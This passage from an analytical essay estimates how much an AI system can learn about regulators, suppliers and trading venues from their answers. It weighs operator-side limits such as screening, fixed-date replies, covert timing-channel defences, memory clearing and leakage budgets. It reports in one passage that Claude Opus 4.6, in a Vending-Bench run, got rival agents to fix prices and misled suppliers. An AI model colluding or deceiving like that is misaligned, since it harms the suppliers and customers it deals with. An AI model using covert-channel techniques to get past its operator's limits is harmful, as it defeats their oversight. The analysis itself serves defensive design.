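In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. In September it added 89 more and promised to release new ones promptly. If the first-cycle shares apply to all applications filed, the FDA turns down about 37 applications a year at the first attempt. The next table shows how much the letters explaining those 37 refusals could add to the 111 bits an outsider gets from the verdicts.

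| What an outsider sees for each refusal | Most bits added in a year |
|---|---|
| Three labels: facility, quality, clinical | 105 |
| A press release naming one reason | 120 |
| A press release naming two reasons | 240 |
| The full list of 11 reasons | 1,740 |

The first row uses the frequencies from the 284 labelled letters, which allow at most 2.8 bits per letter. The other rows use the list of 100 equally common problems, so they are probably too high. A weak trial, for example, is likely to produce several related complaints. Even so, publication probably lets an outsider learn several times as much. It adds much less to what an applicant knows about its own case. A company that files two standard applications a year can expect to receive about 0.64 letters a year, or up to 30 bits, but it can now read everyone else's letters as well.

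A published letter is also harder to interpret than a private one. FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before release, according to *Complete Response Letters*, the page that hosts the database. Outside readers don't have the application the letter criticises, either. If FDA writes that a trial was too small, the applicant knows how many patients it had, but an outsider may have to guess.

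The FDA has released the letters irregularly. Fierce Biotech (2026) reported that the agency stopped releasing new ones in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and posted 14 more in July. The firm called the practice unlawful and asked the FDA to give companies ten days to contest each release, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). IntuitionLabs counted 458 records in the database in August. In October, the FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the agency's commitment to openness about its decisions. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases appeared to have stopped again.

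### The duty to give reasons

The FDA's letters are unusually detailed, but most US federal agencies must usually give some explanation when they deny a written application. The Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that governs how those agencies make decisions, requires them to give prompt notice of the denial. Under section 555(e) of title 5 of the US Code, the notice must include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is self-explanatory.

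The law sets a low minimum for how much a refusal must reveal. A single sentence could satisfy it, and an approval needs no explanation. The duty to explain refusals exists so that people can understand and challenge decisions, which also makes it difficult to remove when the applicant is an AI system. Private firms usually have no such general duty, so a supplier can turn down an offer without giving a reason.

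### Whether companies learn from past decisions

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied FDA reviews of high-risk medical devices. The first company to submit a new type of device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the companies that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device.

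This fits the idea that later applicants don't have to ask questions that were settled during the first application. But the FDA's reviewers also learn from the first device, so the time saved can't all be attributed to what applicants learned. The effect of the guidelines is a clearer case of companies learning from the regulator, though they learned from published rules rather than from decisions on applications.

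Companies also respond to each other's failures. In *Trials and Terminations* (2021), Krieger studied how drug developers responded when a competitor abandoned a project. If the competitor's drug used the same technology for the same disease, companies became more than twice as likely to end their own project. Having one fewer rival could have encouraged them to continue, so the news seems to have mattered more as evidence than as an opportunity. But most of that evidence was about biology, and neither study measures how well companies can predict a regulator's decisions.

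There is still little evidence on the effects of the published letters. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen interviewed in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026), calls refusals "a source of regulatory knowledge" and expects the letters to help developers avoid repeating mistakes. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* quotes an observer who finds them most useful in areas with few earlier drugs. Both are opinions, and better evidence may take years, because a company that redesigns a trial after reading a letter has to run the trial before it can apply for approval.

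### Inferring the law from cases

*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) models how people learn from decided cases. The model helps explain why a decision would be most informative where there are few earlier ones. It places the facts of each case on a line and treats the correct legal outcome as an unknown curve above it. The curve is a Brownian path, which wanders randomly from one point to the next. Deciding a case reveals the curve's height at one point, and judges must guess the rest.

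Suppose the permit office gives every bridge a score that depends on its span and approves it if the score is above zero. It has published two decisions, one that gave a 20-metre bridge a score of +4 and one that gave a 30-metre bridge −2. The best guess for any span in between lies on the straight line joining the two. If the variance of the path grows by 1 for each metre, the uncertainty about a span of x metres is

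variance = (x − 20)(30 − x) / 10

| Span | Expected score | Standard deviation | Chance of approval | Bits in a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 3.4 | 0.95 | 99.98% | 0.003 |
| 25 m | 1.0 | 1.58 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 26.7 m | 0 | 1.49 | 50% | 1.00 |

A precedent therefore settles cases very similar to it and gives less information about distant ones. No decisions beyond 30 metres limit the curve, so the variance there grows by 1 for every extra metre.

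This kind of rule is much harder to learn than a single span limit. Bisection would find one point where approvals give way to rejections, but a wandering curve can cross zero several times, so there may be others nearby. With n evenly spaced precedents, the uncertainty halfway between two neighboring ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. With a single limit, bisection halves the range with each verdict. Real law probably falls between these two cases, since a legislature can write a clear limit and courts can then make exceptions to it.

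### Firms that accept or refuse offers

A firm's answer to an offer is like a permit verdict, except that the person asking loses money on badly chosen offers. *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (Kleinberg and Leighton, 2003) calculates how much a seller loses this way. The seller meets n buyers in turn and names a price to each. A buyer accepts if the price is no higher than what the item is worth to them. The seller's loss, called regret, is the revenue it would have earned from the best single price minus the revenue it actually earned.

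Suppose first that every buyer has the same value, or that one buyer returns each week with the same value. Bisection would find this value quickly, but it would set prices too high about half the time, and each of those costs a whole sale. Kleinberg and Leighton use a more cautious search:

1. The seller starts from the highest price that it knows the buyer will accept and raises it in equal steps.
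2. When the buyer refuses, the value must lie within the last step.
3. The seller goes back to the last accepted price and continues with a much smaller step, equal to the square of the old one when prices run from 0 to 1.

If the item is worth $73 to the buyer and the seller knows only that the value is between $0 and $100, the steps are $50, $25, $6.25 and $0.39. The seller needs 16 offers to find the value to within 39 cents, and the buyer refuses two of them. Bisection needs eight offers, but the buyer refuses three. Over 16 offers, the cautious seller gives up $222 compared with charging exactly $73, and one using bisection gives up $261.

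The gap widens with the number of sales. Bisection's regret can grow in proportion to log n, but the cautious method's regret grows only with log log n, and Kleinberg and Leighton prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each round of steps adds at most a small fixed amount to the regret, and because the step is squared after each round, six rounds are enough even for a million buyers.

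The result is very different when buyers' values differ. If each value is a random draw from an unknown distribution, regret grows at least in proportion to √n, and Kleinberg and Leighton's method comes close to that rate when revenue has a single smooth peak. If the values can follow any pattern, regret grows roughly with n^(2/3). The next table omits constant and logarithmic factors and gives regret as a number of sales at the highest possible price.

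| Buyers | Same value | Random values | Any pattern of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If all buyers value the item equally, one refusal rules out every higher price, but if their values differ, a refusal may only mean that this buyer wanted the item less than most. The seller then has to estimate the share of buyers who would accept each price, most precisely near the best price, where revenue barely changes with price. Two prices δ apart in that range differ in revenue by only about δ², so telling them apart takes about 1/δ⁴ offers. With n offers, the seller can therefore find the best price to within about n^(−1/4), which leaves a loss of about 1/√n per offer, or √n in total.

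The buyers in this model answer honestly, but a regular customer may refuse a good price to get a better one later. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) shows that a seller can still learn if the buyer cares less about future purchases than present ones. If the buyer values them equally, every pricing method can lose a fixed share of revenue, however long the relationship lasts. The bargaining experiments with visible response times suggest that people try to hide what an item is worth to them, though not very successfully.

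A counteroffer reveals more than a refusal. If a supplier can name any whole percentage of the list price from 1 to 100, its answer can carry up to 6.6 bits. But the counteroffer may be a bluff. A supplier that always asks for 20% above its true minimum reveals that minimum to anyone who knows the habit, while a markup that varies unpredictably adds noise.

### Shops run by AI

Experiments in which language models run small businesses give some evidence of how much a system infers in practice. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models a simulated vending machine and $500. A model had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Each product had its own typical price and sensitivity to price changes, which the model could discover only from its sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218,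 compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. However, every model lost track of deliveries or fell into pointless loops in some runs.

A model can't learn much about demand from one machine's sales figures. Suppose a product sells five units a day on average and customers arrive independently. If a higher price cut sales by half, the model would need about five days at each price to notice. If it cut them by a tenth, the model would need about 150 days at each price, so it could test only one pair of prices in a simulated year. A model that starts with a good idea of what a can of cola usually costs has a large advantage.

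In the second version of the test, suppliers bargain and sometimes try to cheat, and each run lasts a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Part of the shortfall could come from choosing the wrong products or paying suppliers too much, so it doesn't measure how badly the models learned demand.

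When Andon Labs had several models run competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to agree on common prices and misled suppliers about what others had offered. It almost certainly knew these tactics from its training, because sales figures don't describe how a cartel works. It needed only a few messages to find out that these rivals would cooperate.

In *Project Vend* (2025), the same company and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model stocked and priced items and talked to customers by chat. The shop lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind. It only once raised a price because of strong demand. When a customer pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because most buyers worked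 for Anthropic, the model announced an end to discounts but resumed them within days.

These failures had little to do with how much information the shop had. The $100 offer showed that one customer would pay more than six times the cost, which the shop might have needed many ordinary sales to discover. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models kept better records of customers and costs and had to check prices before quoting them. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. The tools and models improved at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

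### Orders in financial markets

A trader who sends an order to a stock market usually learns within milliseconds whether it was filled fully, partly or not at all. *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues, 2009) studies dark pools, which are trading venues that don't display other traders' orders. Large investors use them to trade without revealing their plans. Traders can find out how many shares are available only by placing an order.

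If a trader orders v shares and s are available, the trader gets the smaller number. A partial fill therefore reveals s exactly, but a complete fill shows only that s was at least v. Statisticians call such data censored. A trader who always ordered 100 shares would never discover that a pool often had 1,000.

Suppose a pool has no shares to offer 80% of the time and otherwise has 1 to 10 lots of 100 shares, with each number of lots equally likely.

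| Order size | Possible answers | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lot | 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 lots | 6 | 1.08 |
| 10 lots | 11 | 1.39 |

Large orders provide more information, but they also expose more of the trader's plans to whoever is on the other side.

Ganchev and colleagues combine answers to orders of different sizes using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before it ends. Say a trader has sent 100 orders for one lot and 100 orders for five. To estimate how often the pool has at least three lots, the trader multiplies three shares:

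- Of all 200 orders, 40 got at least one lot, or 20%.
- Of the 20 five-lot orders that got at least one lot, 18 got at least two, or 90%.
- Of those 18, 16 got at least three, or 89%.

The product is 16%. The estimate uses the one-lot orders only in the first step, because they are not informative in the other two.

The trader can use such estimates to divide a large order among several pools, sending each additional share to the pool most likely to fill it. The trader can get stuck, however, because a pool that looks poor gets only small orders, which can't show that it has improved. Ganchev and colleagues make the estimates slightly optimistic at the largest size the trader has tested, so that the trader orders a little more there and learns whether the pool can fill it. They prove that the method gets close to the best division after a manageable number of orders, provided that the supply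 in each pool follows a fixed random pattern.

### Volume and noise

Most of the information in such an answer concerns the supply of shares at that instant, which may never matter again. Someone who already knew the pool's long-run pattern would find each answer just as surprising. What accumulates is information about the pattern, and it accumulates slowly. If a trader starts with no idea how often a pool fills a one-lot order, and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, n answers provide roughly

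½ log₂ n − 0.6 bits

about the rate. That is 2.2 bits after 50 orders, 6 bits after 10,000 and 10 bits after 2.5 million.

Traders can make up for this by sending many orders across many stocks and pools. A trader who sends 10,000 orders a day can measure a single fill rate to within one percentage point in a day, which would take 200 years at the permit office's pace. A month of these orders, divided among 2,000 combinations of stock and pool, would provide about 5,500 bits of information about their fill rates.

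High volume also makes weak signals usable. In the earlier example, where each verdict was right only 51.25% of the time, finding the correct limit among ten took at least 3,800 verdicts. The permit office would need 76 years to issue that many, but the trader would have them in about two and a half hours if each verdict were independent. If all the orders within the same minute meet the same conditions, a trading day of six and a half hours provides only 390 independent verdicts, and the search takes about ten trading days. A trader who counts every order as an independent verdict will be far too confident.

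### When other traders respond

A trader who finds a pattern in a market usually profits at somebody's expense, whereas a permit office doesn't lose money when an applicant learns its rule. The people who lose money to the trader have a reason to change what they do, and other traders who find the same pattern compete the profit away. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published patterns that had predicted which stocks would do well. The returns from trading on them were 26% lower in the period after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. Some of the decline came from patterns that had been partly luck, but they estimate that traders who had learned from the research accounted for at least 32 percentage points of the 58% drop.

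The trader's own orders can also change the answer. If a dark pool has 1,000 shares on offer and the trader buys them all, fewer will be left for the next order, and a seller who notices the demand may wait for a better price. Unlike the permit office's span limit, which stays the same after a submission, the market may change after an order. Old answers then become misleading, as they do whenever a rule changes, so a trader may have to discard most of the information that 2.5 million orders could have provided.

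### The three institutions side by side

The next table compares the ceilings. The regulator estimates use the FDA's counts for fiscal 2024. They cover a company that files two standard applications a year and an outsider who sees all 129 original applications and 53 resubmissions. The yearly totals cover verdicts only, and the figure for a letter assumes that it gives 11 reasons from a list of 100 equally common ones. The firm is a supplier that answers one offer a week, 50 weeks a year, and is as likely to accept as to refuse. The market is the dark pool described above, with 10,000 ten-lot orders a day for 250 days. The speeds of change for the supplier and the pool are rough judgements.

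| | Drug regulator | Supplier | Dark pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bits per answer | 0.9 for a standard verdict, 47 for a letter | 1 for yes or no, 6.6 for a counteroffer | 1.4 |
| Answers a year | 2 for one company, 182 for an outsider | 50 | 2.5 million |
| Most bits a year | 1.8 for one company, 164 for an outsider | 50 | 3.5 million, nearly all about momentary supply |
| Time to an answer | 6 to 12 months | Hours to days | Milliseconds |
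| Main noise | Factory problems, missing context, redactions | Bluffing, other offers | Who else is trading |
| Speed of change | Years | Months | Minutes for supply, months or years for patterns |

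## Ways to narrow the channel and what they cost

Regulators, suppliers and trading venues rarely have a reason to limit what an AI system learns from them, so whoever runs the system usually has to do it. In most of the measures below, a go-between (a clerk or a simple program) takes the system's files to the permit office and controls which answers the system gets back and when.

### Screening files first

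If the go-between forwards half as many files, the ceiling of 36 bits a year from verdicts falls by half, but so does the number of permits. Holding back only the designs that the office would probably refuse works better. If 99% of files pass, the ceiling is 0.08 bits per verdict, or about 5 bits a year, and permits rise from 40 to 59 because there are fewer rejections, which are slow.

To raise the approval rate from 80% to 99%, the screener has to catch 96% of the designs that the office would refuse, so somebody must already know the office's rule well. The system also mustn't find out which designs the screener held back. The screener holds back about one design in five, so seeing which ones would give the system up to 0.71 bits per design about what the screener expects the office to refuse, almost as much as the office's verdicts gave before screening. The customer could redo the held-back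 designs by hand, or give them to a copy of the system that has no record of the first attempt.

### Answers on fixed dates

Suppose every review finishes within two months, and the go-between returns each answer exactly two months after the file went in. The waits then reveal nothing, which removes about 4 bits a year if the merits of the files account for 10% of the variation in delay. The average wait rises from 36 days to 60, and each of the five places handles only six files a year, so the system gets 24 permits instead of 40. The most it could learn from verdicts also falls, from 36 bits a year to 22, but only because there are fewer verdicts. Giving the system more places would restore both the permits and this limit.

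An option with smaller drawbacks is to release answers at a few set times, which security researchers call bucketing. In the office that accepts only one combination of 20 yes-or-no choices, the reviewer might check the choices in order and stop at the first wrong one. The time of a rejection would then show how far the reviewer got.

| When a rejection can arrive | Submissions needed on average |
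|---|---|
| After any of the 20 choices | 11 |
| At four times, one for each five choices | 63 |
| At two times, one for each ten choices | 1,024 |
| At one time | 524,000 |

Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, analyse a password check that leaks in a similar way. They also show that bucketing can fail completely even when answers can arrive at only two times. In their counterexample, the attacker names a position in a secret string of bits, and the answer comes early or late depending on the bit there. An attacker who asks about every position gets the whole secret. Bucketing is enough if the delay doesn't depend on what the attacker submits and the ordinary answers are secure by themselves. A delay caused by the office's staffing meets the first condition, but one caused by a reviewer's doubts about a design doesn't.

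Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*, give a bound for attackers who neither choose nor know the inputs. With b possible times and n measurements, the leakage is at most

b log₂(n + 1)

In that situation, how often each time occurs matters, but the order doesn't. With two possible times and 50 answers, the bound is 11.3 bits. The true maximum is 5.7 bits because the two counts must add up to 50. An applicant who chose each file to test something new could learn up to 50 bits.

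Longer gaps between release dates don't always reduce the leak. Suppose one kind of file takes 32 days and another takes 39. If the office posts answers every 10 days, both arrive on day 40, but if it posts them every 12 days, they arrive on days 36 and 48. *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, by Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, shows that a coarser clock can leak more, and proves that this can't happen in a system without randomness if the new interval is a multiple of the old one. Attackers can also work around a coarse clock. When browser makers made their clocks less precise to stop timing attacks, attackers built more precise ones out of simple counters. An applicant could similarly file near-identical designs on different days and see which of them made the next posting date. The office can prevent this by counting the two months from the day each file goes in.

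### Predicting the schedule

Some reviews take far longer than anyone planned, and then a fixed date fails. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, introduced a class of programs that delay a system's outputs and can keep timing leakage below any chosen limit, at a cost in performance. A simple scheme of this kind would work as follows at the permit office:

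1. The go-between promises one answer a week. It stores any answers that are ready early.
2. As long as it keeps the promise, the system sees only the schedule it already expected.
3. If no answer is ready in some week, the go-between switches to one answer every two weeks. After another miss it switches to one every four weeks, and so on.

The timing can reveal only when the misses happened. There can be at most five in a 50-week year, because a sixth would need at least 63 weeks. That allows 5,307 possible patterns of misses, so the timing can leak at most 12.4 bits. If the go-between were free to send or withhold an answer each week, the limit would be 50 bits. Over two years the scheme's limit rises only to 16.7 bits, because the leakage grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the time.

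The drawback is that a single late review halves the rate at which answers go out for the rest of the year. The go-between can reduce this risk by building up a stock of answers before it starts releasing them, but this makes every applicant wait longer.

### Fuzzy time and the Pump

Random delays are the other way to hide timing. Hu (1992) describes "fuzzy time", which the computer maker Digital Equipment built into its VAX security kernel, a program that kept jobs at different secrecy levels apart on one machine. The machine's processors shared a path to memory, so a hostile program could send a 1 by flooding the path with requests and a 0 by sending none, while a second program on another processor read the signal by timing its own requests. This channel carried more than 1,000 bits a second.

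The kernel responded by making every clock unreliable. Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that it delayed each event a program could use to tell the time until the next tick of a clock that ticked at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. The accomplice could then read about 50 signals a second, and the sender couldn't tell when each reading began.

Hu estimated from the designers' own attacks that the rate remaining under fuzzy time was below 10 bits a second. Gray points out that such a test shows only that the channel can carry at least as much as the attacks achieved. Trostle (1993) used a model of the system to predict a rate of about 50 bits a second. Fuzzy time used 5–6% of processor time in benchmarks. It also left programs without an accurate clock, which rules it out for some real-time work, and needed so many random numbers that the designers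 accepted lower-quality ones.

The United States Naval Research Laboratory's Pump handles a different problem. A less secret system needs to send messages to a more secret one and know that they arrived, but the secret side could hide information in the timing of its acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, place a trusted device between the two:

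1. The Pump puts each incoming message in a buffer and acknowledges it itself.
2. It delivers the messages to the secret side at whatever speed that side can take them.
3. It times its own acknowledgements at random, with an average that follows the secret side's recent response times.

In normal use, the sender waits about as long as it would without the Pump. A hostile program on the secret side can still affect the acknowledgements by slowing down, but this raises the moving average and delays later signals too. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a buffer that holds n messages cuts the worst-case capacity by a factor of n. For example, if an acknowledgement takes at least a millisecond, a buffer of 50 messages lowers the limit from 1,000 bits a second to 20.

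The Pump's random delays have no maximum, because if they did, a sender could get a clear signal through by waiting longer than that. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump in Mitigating Covert Timing Channels*, devised a method of sending information through the Pump. The method works indefinitely if the delays have a maximum but delivers only a finite number of bits if they don't. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005), in *The Pump*, describe difficulties with manufacturing and certifying the device.

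A Pump at the permit office would let the system submit its next file at a pace based on recent reviews, regardless of what had just happened to the last file. It couldn't hide the decision, because the applicant needs to know it.

Hiding the rest with noise requires long delays. Suppose the office's waits have a standard deviation of 10 days, and the merits account for 10% of the variance. Cutting that share to 1% requires adding a random delay with a standard deviation of 30 days. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, as in the Pump, it also adds 30 days to the average wait, compared with 24 days for the fixed two-month date. The random delay still leaves roughly 0.4 bits a year.

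Gray proposes a compromise: choosing at random, at each tick of a shared clock, whether the processors compete for the path to memory or take fixed turns. The leakage falls almost in proportion to the share of time they spend taking turns. The go-between could likewise choose at random, file by file, to hold 90% of the answers until the two-month date and pass on the rest at once. This would remove at least 90% of the information in the waits and add about 22 days to the average wait.

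### Reasons and memory

If the office puts one of 32 codes on each rejection, the codes can carry 50 bits a year, more than the verdicts. The go-between could pass on only the technical codes and replace the rest with "other". Suppose all 32 codes are equally common, with 24 concerning engineering and eight concerning the office's preferences and procedures. Replacing those eight removes an average of only 0.75 of the 5 bits in a code, but all the information removed is about the office. The system still learns that the objection wasn't technical. Some reasons are also hard to classify, since "spans over 25 metres need a central pier" is both an engineering instruction and part of the office's rule.

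Withholding every code removes all 50 bits, but it can make designs much harder to correct. In the earlier example of a design with five choices and ten options each, naming the first wrong choice cut the search from about 100,000 attempts to about 50.

Clearing the system's memory after each file limits what it can learn to the 0.72 bits in a single verdict. If it has to remember a project through three rounds, the limit rises to 2.2 bits. Keeping customers' transcripts separate stops copies of the system from pooling what they learn. None of these measures works if the developer trains the next version on the transcripts.

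A system with no memory of past rejections repeats its mistakes. If one design in ten has an arch and the office rejects every arch, the system will get about five such rejections a year, each occupying a place for two months. With a memory, it might need only one rejection to learn to avoid arches.

### Three measures at the permit office

The next table adds three measures in turn: screening until 99% of files pass, returning every answer after two months, and withholding the rejection codes. The figures for waits are estimates that assume the merits account for 10% of the variation in delay. The other figures are maximums.

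| Measures in force | Verdicts, bits a year | Waits | Codes | Total | Permits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 3.8 | 50.0 | 89.9 | 40 |
| Screening | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 12.3 | 59 |
| Screening and fixed dates | 2.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 30 |
| All three | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 30 |

Screening accounts for most of the narrowing. With all three measures, a system that had narrowed the office down to 16 types would need at least 20 months on average to get the last 4 bits, instead of six weeks. The customer gives up a quarter of its permits and has to pay for a screener. Somebody also has to deal with rejections without the system's help, but only about once every three years.

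### A budget of bits

These ceilings are averages. A rejection after screening carries 6.64 bits of surprise, so an unlucky year could reveal much more than 2.4 bits. A leakage budget sets a firm limit instead. With a budget of B bits, the go-between ensures that the system can see at most 2^B different transcripts, whatever it submits. Let p be the best chance of success that the system could have without any transcript, for example at guessing the office's rule. Then

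chance of success with the transcript ≤ 2^B × p

As in the earlier count of verdict sequences, the system can make only one guess per transcript, and each guess had a chance of at most p of being right. If the office accepts one combination in 2²⁰, a budget of 10 bits keeps the system's chance of guessing it below one in 1,000. If there are only 16 possible rules, the same budget guarantees nothing.

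Data analysts use the same argument to protect test sets, the examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure a model's accuracy. If developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its score, they fit it to the quirks of the test set, and the score becomes too high. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that limiting the number of bits the test set returns limits this overfitting. For a model chosen in advance, the chance that its score on n examples is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). After B bits of feedback, the bound is 2^B times as large.

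| Bits returned by a test set of 10,000 examples | Largest error, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 36 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a related idea to machine-learning competitions. Its leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose a team enters 1,000 times and the leaderboard rounds scores to steps of five percentage points. Showing every score could reveal up to 4,392 bits. If the displayed score can never fall, far fewer sequences are possible, and the maximum is 139 bits.

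Dwork and colleagues also describe a reusable test set that counts a query against its limit only when a model's score on the test data differs noticeably from its score on the training data. Otherwise it returns the training score, which the developers already know. A go-between could do something similar by predicting each verdict from the published bridge code and passing on verdicts only until two have contradicted its predictions. Over a year of 50 files, the system could then see only 1,276 possible histories. These carry at most 10.3 bits, however the system chooses its files, provided that the answers arrive on fixed dates. After the second contradiction, a person has to handle the remaining files.

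### Objections

Withholding verdicts from a system that designs bridges can make its designs worse, because it loses feedback it could use to improve them. The loss is small if the system is already an excellent engineer, since the verdicts teach it mostly about the office that issues them, but larger if it is a mediocre one. Simulations, load tests and a review by an independent engineer can replace some of that feedback, but they cost money and can't show whether a bridge suits the town.

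Applicants may also have a legal right to reasons. But the applicant is normally the firm that uses the system, and the firm can obtain the reasons without showing the office's letter to the system. The office doesn't have to change anything. The firm needs staff who can read the letters and correct the designs, which removes part of the benefit of using the system.

One objection to adding noise is that repeated submissions can average it away. Rakotonirina and Köpf, in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, analyse how attackers combine many measurements. When a program consists of n independent parts, an attacker can work on each part separately, so the effort of a deterministic attack can grow in proportion to n instead of exponentially. If the attacker picks inputs at random and accepts a chance ε of failure, the number of measurements grows with n ln(n/ε). Their attacker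 only compares times with one another, so adding the same delay to every answer doesn't hide the differences, but it does slow the channel down. Millen mentions a system with an adjustable setting that lengthened every request to the operating system, so the operator could reduce the leak as far as they liked.

With the 30-day random delay at the permit office, an applicant needs 99 near-identical files instead of nine to learn half a bit about their merits. That is about two years' worth of files, so a patient applicant could still average out the noise. Fixed dates avoid this weakness because they add no noise, and a leakage budget already counts repeated files.

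The hardest objection to answer is that a ceiling on verdicts does not limit what the system learns from documents, specifications or pretraining. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 2,000-letter page can carry about as much information as 55 years of verdicts at 36 bits a year. A client who writes "no arches, the chief reviewer hates them" in a specification has bypassed the go-between. The ceiling therefore achieves little unless the same budget covers everything the system reads. It is too late to limit the general knowledge of institutions that a model has already gained from pretraining on human text, but a budget can still limit what it learns about a particular office, such as who reviews the files this year and what they dislike.
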